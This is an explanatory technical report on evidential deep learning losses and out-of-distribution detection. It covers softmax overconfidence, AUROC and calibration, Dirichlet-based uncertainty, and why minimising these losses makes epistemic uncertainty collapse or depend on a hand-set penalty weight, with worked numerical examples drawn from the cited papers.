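# Uncertainty-aware training losses and failures of out-of-distribution detection

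## What are predicted uncertainty, out-of-distribution detection and collapse?

An uncertainty-aware training loss trains a neural network to output a measure of how uncertain each prediction is, along with the prediction itself. Most work on these losses concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, so a network trained on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a cat as some digit. The photograph is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input because it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A new handwritten digit is *in-distribution*. OOD detection is the task of telling the two kinds of input apart, so that a person or a backup system can handle the unfamiliar ones.

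Evidential losses are the best-known attempt to get this from training alone. They train the network to output a distribution over class probabilities that is meant to be wide for unfamiliar inputs and narrow for familiar ones. Sometimes this distribution collapses, meaning that it is equally narrow, or equally wide, for every input. Collapse does not always ruin detection, because of how researchers score detectors.

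### Softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with K classes ends in K raw numbers, the logits z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

People commonly read the largest softmax probability as the network's confidence. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) keeps the order of the classes but raises the top probability to about 0.87.

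The probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Training also adjusts the logits only on training inputs and does not directly control them on other inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the problem to the exponential, because small changes in the logits produce large changes in the probabilities. They fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step. Between about 60 and 100 degrees, a standard network classified it as a 2 with high probability.

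Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's top probability tends to 1 as an input is scaled up without limit in almost any direction. A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, input). It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays inside one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two logits tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows forever. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a top probability of 0.73 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. Dividing all logits by a constant does not stop the top probability from tending to 1.

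The theorem applies only to unbounded input spaces, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. In practice, though, strange images can easily produce high confidence. The behaviour depends on the type of classifier. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs decay with distance from stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

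### From a score to a decision

An OOD detector computes a score u(x) for each input x and flags x when the score is at least a threshold τ. A higher score means x is more likely to be OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, sets the problem up this way. Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means the input is familiar. The simplest score is one minus the top softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.

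Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals. A blurry photograph of a dog is a harder case. The image statistics have changed, but "dog" is still the right answer, so the benchmark treats the photograph as in-distribution.

OOD test sets also differ in difficulty and are usually divided into *near* and *far*. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of other kinds of objects. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near sets as those that differ from the training images only in meaning, and far sets as those that also differ in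 style. This distinction is hard to make for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues instead sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Some of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore a result of how the sets were sorted.

### Why only the ranking counts

Lowering the threshold τ catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms on in-distribution inputs. The standard way to summarize performance across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as τ varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

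This probability depends only on the order of the scores. The table gives four invented cases. Each has four familiar and four OOD inputs, which makes sixteen pairs to compare.

| Case | In-distribution scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores low | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |
| Same scores plus 0.6 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.67, 0.68, 0.69 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |
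| Overlapping | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55, 0.95 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| All tied | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the average uncertainty on OOD inputs is about 0.07, which is far too low for inputs unlike anything in the training set. The detector is still good, since only one of the sixteen pairs is in the wrong order (0.05 against 0.06). Adding 0.6 to every score makes the model look very unsure of familiar inputs but doesn't change the AUROC. In the third case, OOD inputs are more uncertain on average, 0.49 against 0.45, but detection is no better than chance. Ties can also reduce detection to chance. Truncating the first row's scores to one decimal place turns them all into 0.0, which lowers the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.5.

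The noise experiment on MNIST is a real example of the first row. An average confidence of 91% on pure noise is plainly too high, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, make the general point that OOD detection depends only on whether one input gets a higher uncertainty than another, not on the size of the difference.

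However, using a detector requires choosing a threshold τ, and a shift in the scores can make an old threshold useless without changing AUROC. In the first row, a threshold of 0.045 catches all four OOD inputs with one false alarm. In the second row, the same threshold flags every input. FPR@95, a measure often reported alongside AUROC, describes performance at a single threshold. It is the share of familiar inputs flagged when τ is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

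AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose ten inputs in a thousand are OOD, and a detector catches nine of them while flagging 10% of the rest. It raises 108 alarms, 99 of them false. The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, reflects these false alarms because precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's text experiments, on news stories, OOD items made up 4.5% of the test set, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.92 and an AUPR of 0.56.

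### Calibration is a separate property

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes it in the standard way, sorting predictions into 15 equal confidence bins and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the subject prominent by reporting that calibration had got worse even as classification errors fell. It also found that a simple fix, dividing all logits by one fitted constant (temperature scaling), often worked best.

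Researchers normally check calibration on in-distribution data, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over to OOD data. A model that assigns 10% to each of ten equally common classes, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated but has an OOD-detection AUROC of 0.5. A method can also be better at OOD detection than another but worse calibrated. *VOLTA* (2026) compares methods trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Its own method reached an AUROC of 0.80, while Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions with random units switched off, reached 0.84 with considerably worse calibration.

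Detecting a network's mistakes is a different task from detecting OOD inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network, each trained with a different recipe. Top softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.85. It separated OOD inputs from correctly classified familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar inputs with an AUROC of only 0.68. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the network's intermediate layers, was at chance for detecting mistakes (0.50) but scored 0.90 for OOD detection, whether the familiar inputs were classified correctly or not. A low top probability seems mostly to indicate that an input is hard to classify, which is only sometimes true of unfamiliar inputs.

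### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the Dirichlet distribution

Hard and unfamiliar correspond to two kinds of uncertainty that the literature commonly distinguishes. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more training data cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. A coin that has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed both get a forecast of 50%. The uncertainty about the first coin is nearly all aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the second is also epistemic because nobody knows how often it lands heads.

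A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over possible probability vectors. It is narrow for the well-tested coin and wide for the new one, a difference that a single probability vector cannot represent. For K classes, the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has K positive concentration parameters α_1 to α_K, and its density at a probability vector (p_1, …, p_K) is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(α_k − 1).

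Most later work has kept Sensoy and colleagues' interpretation of these parameters. The network outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class, called the *evidence*, and α_k = e_k + 1. The sum of all the α_k is the total strength S. The predicted probability of class k is the mean, α_k / S, and the uncertainty is K / S, known as *vacuity*. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence, because S then equals K, and it falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), evidential training is supposed to produce high vacuity on OOD inputs.

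The other common epistemic score is *mutual information*. Entropy measures how spread out a probability vector is, from 0 for a certain outcome up to ln K when all K classes are equally likely. The entropy of the mean prediction is the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy, estimated by drawing many probability vectors from the Dirichlet and averaging their entropies. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, which Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use as a measure of unfamiliarity. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey, explains that one more label would reveal a lot about the underlying probabilities where the model has little data, but not where it has plenty.

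Three Dirichlet distributions over three classes show how the scores come apart (entropies use natural logarithms):

| α | Mean prediction | Vacuity | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.03 |

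The first is flat, so every probability vector is equally likely, which represents complete ignorance. The second is a confident prediction of class 1. The third has strong evidence, nine units per class, that the three classes are about equally likely. Vacuity is the same for the second and third, as it should be if it is to measure how much the model knows regardless of how hard the input is to classify. Mutual information is also nearly the same for these two. Total entropy and the top probability, however, are identical for the first and third.

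An ordinary softmax classifier outputs only the mean column. Malinin and Gales point out that multiplying every α_k by the same constant leaves the mean unchanged, so standard training does not determine S. They also tested whether the distinction helps detection by adding heavy noise to MNIST digits and measuring how well the digits could be told apart from characters of other alphabets. For a standard network, the AUROC of the entropy score fell from 0.99 to 0.58. Their Dirichlet network kept 0.998 when the score was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which measures how flat the density is. However, their training procedure uses examples of OOD data. Mutual information also failed on the noisy digits, as ordinary entropy did, so "epistemic" scores are not interchangeable. We return later to whether epistemic uncertainty is the right quantity for detection.

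### Three kinds of collapse

Collapse means epistemic uncertainty no longer depends on the input in any useful way. It takes three forms, which differ in the level at which the uncertainty stays.

In *collapse to certainty*, the model outputs almost no epistemic uncertainty for any input. With three classes, S might be in the tens of thousands for every input, and vacuity around 0.0001.

*Constant uncertainty* means that the model outputs nearly the same epistemic uncertainty for all inputs, at a level that some training setting fixes. For example, S might be near 30 and vacuity near 0.1 for a digit, a cat and random noise. Changing the setting would shift these values for all three inputs together.

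*Collapse to ignorance*: the model outputs almost no evidence for any input, familiar ones included. S stays near 3 and vacuity near 1.

All three definitions concern the level of uncertainty, whereas AUROC depends on how it ranks inputs. Suppose a model has collapsed to certainty, with S at about 30,000 for familiar inputs and about 15,000 for OOD ones. The vacuities are then 0.0001 and 0.0002. Neither value meaningfully describes what the model knows, but a detector that ranks inputs by vacuity would be perfect. A rule that flags any input with vacuity above 0.5 would flag none of these inputs, and after a collapse to ignorance it would flag every input, regardless of the AUROC.

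## What do evidential losses ask a network to predict?

A training label gives an image's class but not how wide its Dirichlet distribution should be, so an evidential loss has to set the total strength S by some other means. Some losses use a target that the designer picks. Others reward evidence for the correct class and add a penalty that pulls the distribution towards the flat Dirichlet. The form of that penalty determines whether the evidence can grow without limit.

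Most of these losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL[q ‖ p] is the average of ln(q/p) over values drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same and large when p is tiny where q is likely. Swapping q and p therefore gives a different measure. In the formulas below, c is the correct class, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

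### Prior Networks: a target set by hand

Malinin and Gales introduced Prior Networks in 2018. Each training input gets a target Dirichlet: a narrow one in the corner of the correct class if the input is in-distribution, and a flat one if it is OOD. Training therefore needs OOD examples. Malinin and Gales suggested generating synthetic points at the edge of the training data, or borrowing a different dataset. With γ as the weight of the OOD part, the loss is:

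L = average over in-distribution inputs of KL[Dir(target) ‖ Dir(α)] + γ · average over OOD inputs of KL[Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α)]

In their follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales set the in-distribution target to 1 + ν for the correct class and 1 for every other class, with ν around 100. With three classes, the target is (101, 1, 1), which has a vacuity of about 0.03. The value of ν is a training setting and does not depend on how many similar images the network has seen.

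The same paper reversed the direction of the KL divergence. The original "forward" direction works when labels are clean but fails when similar inputs carry different labels. Suppose a smudged shape has label 1 half the time and label 2 the other half. The effective target is an even mixture of Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 101, 1), with a peak in each of two corners and almost no mass between them. Forward KL is large wherever the target has mass and the prediction has little, so a single Dirichlet has to spread out to cover both corners. The best fit is about Dir(0.28, 0.28, 0.17), whose total strength of 0.73 is even lower than the flat distribution's 3.

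Reverse KL, KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(target)], has its minimum at the average of the two sets of parameters, (51, 51, 1). That Dirichlet is narrow and centered halfway between classes 1 and 2, so it represents strong evidence that the shape is ambiguous.

Malinin and Gales observed this difference on an artificial dataset with three overlapping classes. The forward-trained network had higher mutual information along the class boundaries than on OOD points, the opposite of what a detector needs. The reverse-trained network had low mutual information inside the training region and high mutual information outside it. On CIFAR-10, without any auxiliary loss, the forward-trained network misclassified 14.7% of test images and the reverse-trained network 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network.

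### Sensoy's loss: squared error plus a penalty

Sensoy and colleagues removed the OOD examples from training. They used subjective logic, a formalism that divides one unit of belief among the classes and leaves the remainder as uncertainty. The belief in class k is e_k / S, and the remainder, called vacuity, is K / S. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one of them and none for the others, S is 40 + 10 = 50, the belief in that class is 0.8, and the vacuity is 0.2.

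They considered three ways to reward a good fit to the label:

- ln S − ln α_c, the ordinary log loss of the mean prediction α_c / S. A loss of this type, which inserts the mean into a standard formula, is a *plug-in* loss.
- ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), the log loss averaged over all the probability vectors in the Dirichlet. Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs.
- The squared error between the label and the probability vector, again averaged over the Dirichlet.

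They chose squared error because, in their experiments, both log losses produced excessively high belief and less stable results. They left the theory of why to later work. The full loss for one training input is:

L = Σ_k (y_k − α_k/S)² + Σ_k α_k(S − α_k) / (S²(S + 1)) + λ_t · KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which falls as evidence accumulates. Together they equal the expected squared error. The third part, the KL term, penalises only evidence for incorrect classes, because α̃ is a copy of α with the correct class's entry reset to 1. Sensoy and colleagues designed the term this way to penalise only departures from "I do not know" that do not help to fit the data, so that total evidence would shrink to zero for inputs that the network cannot classify correctly.

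Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the network outputs evidence (2, 1, 0). Then α = (3, 2, 1), S = 6, and the mean prediction is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

- Squared error: (1/2)² + (1/3)² + (1/6)² = 0.389.
- Variance: (1/4 + 2/9 + 5/36) / 7 = 0.087.
- KL term: resetting the first entry gives α̃ = (1, 2, 1), and the divergence from the flat Dirichlet is ln 3 − 5/6 = 0.265.

The total at full penalty weight is 0.741. Multiplying the evidence by ten, to (20, 10, 0), improves the mean prediction to (0.64, 0.33, 0.03) and lowers the first two parts of the loss to 0.244 and 0.014. But it also changes α̃ to (1, 11, 1), which raises the KL term to ln 66 − 10(1/11 + 1/12) = 2.447. The table adds a third output, with the same 20 units of evidence for class 1 but only one unit for class 2.

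| Evidence (class 1 correct) | Squared error | Variance | KL term | Total at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.389 | 0.087 | 0.265 | 0.741 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 0.244 | 0.014 | 2.447 | 2.706 |
| (20, 1, 0) | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.265 | 0.299 |

The KL term is identical in the first and third rows, even though the third has ten times as much evidence for the correct class. The second row's penalty is so large because of its ten units of misleading evidence.

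Sensoy and colleagues raise the weight λ_t during training by setting it to min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current epoch (a full pass through the training data). Early in training the network misclassifies many inputs, and a full-strength penalty could push their evidence to zero before the network has learned to classify them. At a weight of 0.1, the first two rows of the table have almost the same total, about 0.503. By the tenth epoch, when the weight reaches 1, the second row's total is more than three times the first's.

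### Turning raw outputs into evidence

The last layer of a network can output any real number z, but evidence cannot be negative, so each method applies an activation function to z. The three common choices are ReLU, max(0, z); softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)); and the exponential, exp(z).

| Raw output z | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.01 | 148 |
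| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 22,026 |

Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which can output exactly zero evidence, giving a vacuity of 1. But ReLU is flat for negative z, which can stop the network from learning, as a later section explains. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that always has some slope. The exponential makes evidence much more sensitive to the raw output. Raising z from 5 to 10 doubles the evidence under ReLU but multiplies it by about 150 under the exponential.

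Malinin and Gales used the exponential for a different reason. Setting α_k = exp(z_k), without adding 1, makes the mean prediction exactly the softmax. But α_k can then fall below 1, where the Dirichlet density concentrates at the edges and α_k − 1 is negative, so it can't be interpreted as a count of observations.

### Belief Matching and Posterior Networks

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, approached the same problem through Bayes' rule. They start with a flat Dirichlet over an image's class probabilities and treat the label as an observation. Nearly every training image is unique, so each has only one observation, and the updated Dirichlet for a three-class problem has parameters (2, 1, 1). A weaker prior would let the label count for more, but it would also push the α_k towards zero, where the gradients of the loss become very large. Standard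 networks also start training with α_k near 1 in this set-up.

Their solution, called Belief Matching, keeps the flat prior and reduces its influence with a penalty weight λ:

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) + λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

The first part is the expected log loss, one of the options Sensoy and colleagues rejected. The KL term covers every entry of α, including the correct class's. For a single labelled image, the loss is lowest when α_c = 1 + 1/λ and every other entry is 1. With λ = 0.1, one label counts as ten observations.

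Posterior Networks have a similar loss but a different output layer. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, minimise the expected log loss minus a small multiple of the entropy of the Dirichlet:

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) − λ · H(Dir(α))

Subtracting the entropy H rewards a wide distribution. The flat Dirichlet has the same density everywhere, so its KL divergence from Dir(α) is −H(Dir(α)) minus a constant (0.69 for three classes). The constant does not affect training, so this is the same loss as Belief Matching. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001. At that weight, a single label would count as 100,000 observations if the network could choose its evidence freely, but in their design the evidence comes from an estimate of the density of the training data around an input. This report covers density-based outputs later, with the remedies.

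*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) showed that reverse-KL Prior Networks belong to the same family. Without its OOD term, the Prior Network loss is the Belief Matching loss rescaled, with ν = 1/λ. A hand-set target of 100 units of evidence therefore gives the same minimum as a Bayesian penalty weighted by 0.01.

### Evidence for the correct class has no ceiling in Sensoy's version

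Resetting the correct class's entry in the KL term changes which level of evidence the loss favours. Suppose all the evidence is for the correct class, so that α = (1 + e, 1, 1). Sensoy's KL term is then exactly zero, and the rest of the loss simplifies to 10 / (S(S + 1)). More evidence always lowers it. Belief Matching, by contrast, has a minimum at e = 1/λ:

| Evidence for the correct class | Sensoy's loss | Belief Matching, λ = 0.1 |
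|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.419 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.677 |

Even without a ceiling, evidence stays finite in practice because training stops after a finite time and the pull towards more evidence weakens as evidence grows. The slope of the loss shrinks roughly as 1/S³ under Sensoy's squared error and as 1/S² under the expected log loss, so at S = 300 it is about thirty times smaller for squared error. This may be why Sensoy and colleagues found that the log losses, used with the same kind of penalty, produced excessive belief. A plug-in loss has no ceiling either, because the mean probability of the correct class keeps approaching 1 as its evidence grows.

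Summaries of the method often get this detail wrong. Shen and colleagues write Sensoy's penalty as if it covered the whole Dirichlet, which would create a ceiling. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct formula in its text, but its comparison table describes the penalty as applying only to misclassified samples. The penalty applies to every input with evidence for a wrong class. In the earlier example with evidence (20, 10, 0), the network correctly predicts class 1, but the penalty is still 2.447.

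*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of an upper limit on evidence gives the network a shortcut for lowering the loss, which is to make its internal features and weights larger. This amplifies the evidence for any input that strongly activates the network, including noise. The proposed method keeps the squared error but applies the KL penalty to all classes. It also replaces the last layer with one that uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of an input's feature vector with a learned prototype for each class. Because this layer ignores the vector's length, the evidence for a class cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

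Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 with SVHN (house numbers) as the OOD set, compared with 0.80 for Sensoy's method. Their method uses both a new penalty and a new layer, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributes.

Penalising all evidence can make the network too uncertain about clear inputs. In the three-class example with squared error and a full-weight KL penalty on the whole Dirichlet, the loss is lowest when evidence for the correct class is just over 0.5, which gives a vacuity of about 0.85 even for a perfectly clear image. At a weight of 0.1, the best level of evidence is about 6. The penalty weight therefore matters far more than in Sensoy's version, where it has no effect on inputs whose evidence is all for the correct class. Tang and colleagues chose the weight using validation data, settling on 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for a set of blood-cell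 images.

Liu and colleagues also restore the full penalty, but start from the expected log loss. They interpret 1/λ as the number of observations each label counts as, a standard device in generalised Bayesian inference, and object that removing the correct class from the penalty destroys this interpretation. They make the penalty weight depend on the total strength that the network has output so far in training, instead of using Sensoy's fixed schedule. They also let the prior's strength vary from the usual K, when there is no evidence, towards a chosen constant as evidence accumulates.

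Other variants change the constant 1 in α_k = e_k + 1. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) makes this constant adjustable and simplifies the training objective. According to Tang and colleagues, this variant still does not restrict evidence for the correct class.

### Evidential regression

The same idea extends to networks that predict a number instead of a class. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that the true value y comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown. The network outputs four numbers, μ₀, κ, α and β, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over that mean and variance. It plays the part that the Dirichlet plays in classification. (Amini and colleagues write ν for κ; *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) uses κ.) The outputs give three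 quantities:

- the prediction, μ₀;
- the aleatoric uncertainty, β / (α − 1), which is the expected noise in y;
- the epistemic uncertainty, β / (κ(α − 1)), which is the variance of the unknown mean.

The epistemic uncertainty is the aleatoric uncertainty divided by κ, which acts as a count of imaginary observations. If the aleatoric uncertainty is 4, the epistemic uncertainty is 2 when κ = 2 and 0.02 when κ = 200.

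The loss has two parts. One is the negative log-likelihood of y after averaging over all possible means and variances, which follows a Student-t distribution centred on μ₀. The other is a penalty on evidence, scaled by the size of the error:

λ · |y − μ₀| · (2κ + α)

Amini and colleagues could not copy Sensoy's penalty because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Replacing zero with a small number made the results very sensitive to the number they chose. Their substitute has a similar gap, however. With κ = 10 and α = 5, an error of 0.5 adds 12.5λ to the loss, but a perfect prediction adds nothing at any level of evidence. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that λ = 0 leads to overconfidence and a large λ to inflated uncertainty.

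### What the inventors claimed

The least controversial claim about evidential networks was that they are fast. They need one forward pass per input, while ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need several. On a small housing-price dataset, Amini and colleagues measured 0.85 milliseconds for their method, 3.24 for dropout with five samples and 3.35 for an ensemble of five networks. Joo and colleagues likewise point out that their loss takes about as much computation as the ordinary one, though their main claims were better accuracy and calibration.

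Malinin and Gales also claimed that a single network could separate different kinds of uncertainty. They distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, *distributional* uncertainty (which arises when an input does not resemble the training data), and uncertainty about the network's weights. Their Dirichlet represents the first two. They left out the third by using a single set of weights, assuming that this would be adequate with enough data and suitable regularisation. Most later evidential methods make the same simplification, so only the Dirichlet can represent a lack of knowledge.

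The most ambitious claim was that these networks would be highly uncertain on OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales included OOD examples in training and reported an AUROC of 0.985 for separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. Sensoy and colleagues claimed "unprecedented success" at OOD detection without such examples. They trained one network on MNIST digits and tested it on images of letters, and trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. In both tests, their network's predictions on the unfamiliar images had higher entropy than those of the competing methods.

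The claim is stronger than these tests support. To compare methods fairly, Sensoy and colleagues measured the entropy of the mean prediction instead of vacuity, so the results do not show that vacuity detects OOD inputs. The plots also show entropy only for unfamiliar images, with no comparison to familiar ones.

Charpentier and colleagues, and Amini and colleagues, also claimed that their methods estimate uncertainty reliably on OOD inputs without OOD training data. As an illustration, Amini and colleagues trained a network on noisy values of x³ for x between −4 and 4. Its epistemic uncertainty grew when they extended the test range to ±6.

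Apart from the Prior Network loss, every loss in this section is an average over in-distribution training inputs, so no term directly lowers the evidence on unfamiliar inputs. Charpentier and colleagues raised this problem for Prior Networks, whose outputs can take any value on OOD inputs unlike those used in training. They also found that Prior Networks trained without OOD examples became more confident far from the data. The same objection applies to Sensoy's networks and to Belief Matching, which also output their Dirichlet parameters directly. In those methods, low evidence on an unfamiliar input can only come from how the network generalises.

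## What uncertainty remains when an evidential loss is fully minimised?

Evidential losses do control the evidence on inputs like the training data. Epistemic uncertainty there should fall as the network sees more examples, but minimising the loss does not make it fall. With an expected loss and no penalty, the best solution has no epistemic uncertainty, even after ten examples. Adding a penalty leaves some uncertainty, but the amount depends on the penalty weight λ, not on how much data the network has seen.

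### With no penalty, certainty is always best

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) made the argument in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* with the example of a single coin. The learner has to estimate only the probability of heads. It represents its uncertainty about that probability with a two-class Dirichlet distribution, which should be wide after ten tosses and narrow after ten thousand.

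The expected log loss and expected squared error average a loss over the Dirichlet, which is equivalent to drawing a forecast at random from it before each coin toss and taking the average loss. Suppose a distribution puts half its weight on a 0.5 probability of heads and half on 0.9. If the coin lands heads, the log loss is 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.11 for a forecast of 0.9, which averages 0.40. Always forecasting the mean, 0.7, gives a loss of only 0.36. If the coin lands tails, the average loss is 1.50 for the random forecasts and 1.20 for the mean forecast.

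The mean wins both times because of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards, as these two do):

loss(average forecast) ≤ average of loss(forecast)

Collapsing the distribution onto its mean never raises the loss, whatever the labels are. For squared error, it reduces the loss by exactly the variance term in Sensoy's loss.

Suppose 70% of the tosses were heads and the Dirichlet has the right mean, 0.7. The expected log loss per toss is 0.664 at a total strength S of 10 and 0.616 at S = 100, and it approaches 0.611 as S grows. These figures depend only on the share of heads, so they are the same for 7 heads in 10 tosses and for 7,000 in 10,000. In both cases, an infinitely narrow Dirichlet minimises the loss.

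Bengs and colleagues proved this for any convex loss and any second-order distribution, not only the Dirichlet. They also simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. With no penalty, the distribution that minimised the loss had zero entropy at every sample size.

Jürgens and colleagues extended the coin argument to networks whose output varies with the input, and to regression and count data as well as classification. They assumed a network flexible enough to produce any distribution at each training input, and proved that a point mass at every training input minimises the loss. Their theorem does not rule out other minimisers. For the log loss and squared error, though, Jensen's inequality is strict whenever a Dirichlet has any spread, so no such Dirichlet minimises the loss.

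No training run can reach infinite evidence, so they also looked at what happens during training. They trained a small network on 1,000 examples, each with a single input number and a yes-or-no label whose true probability lay between 0.5 and 0.9. They repeated this from 40 random starting points for up to 15,000 epochs. The two Dirichlet parameters, averaged over the inputs, were still growing at the end, so the network's reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped. Adding an entropy penalty made the parameters grow far more slowly.

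Plug-in losses have a different problem. They use only the mean of the Dirichlet, so they leave S undetermined. In the same experiment, networks trained on identical data with a plug-in loss reached very different parameters depending on their random starting weights. A penalty reduced this variation too.

### With a penalty, the total strength is the same for every familiar input

With a penalty, an infinitely narrow Dirichlet no longer minimises the loss. Shen and colleagues derived the exact resulting optimum for the family of losses that includes Belief Matching.

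Take an input x, and let η_k be the true probability that an input like x has label k. Write q for the Dirichlet that the network outputs, and E for an average over probability vectors p drawn from q. Averaged over the possible labels, the Belief Matching loss is:

L = Σ_k η_k · E[−ln p_k] + λ · KL[q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

Dividing by λ does not move the minimum. The flat Dirichlet has a constant density, so its KL term is just the average of ln q(p) plus a constant. With ν = 1/λ, this gives:

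L/λ = E[ln q(p) − Σ_k νη_k ln p_k] + constant

The sum is the logarithm of the product of the terms p_k^(νη_k). Apart from a constant factor, that product is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + νη_k. The whole expression is therefore another KL divergence:

L/λ = KL[q ‖ Dir(1 + νη_1, …, 1 + νη_K)] + constant

A KL divergence is lowest when its two distributions are equal, so the optimum is α_k = 1 + νη_k for every class. The η_k sum to one, so the total strength is:

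S = K + ν

and the vacuity is K / (K + ν). Neither formula contains the number of training examples. The data determine how the ν units of evidence are divided among the classes, but the designer determines how many units there are.

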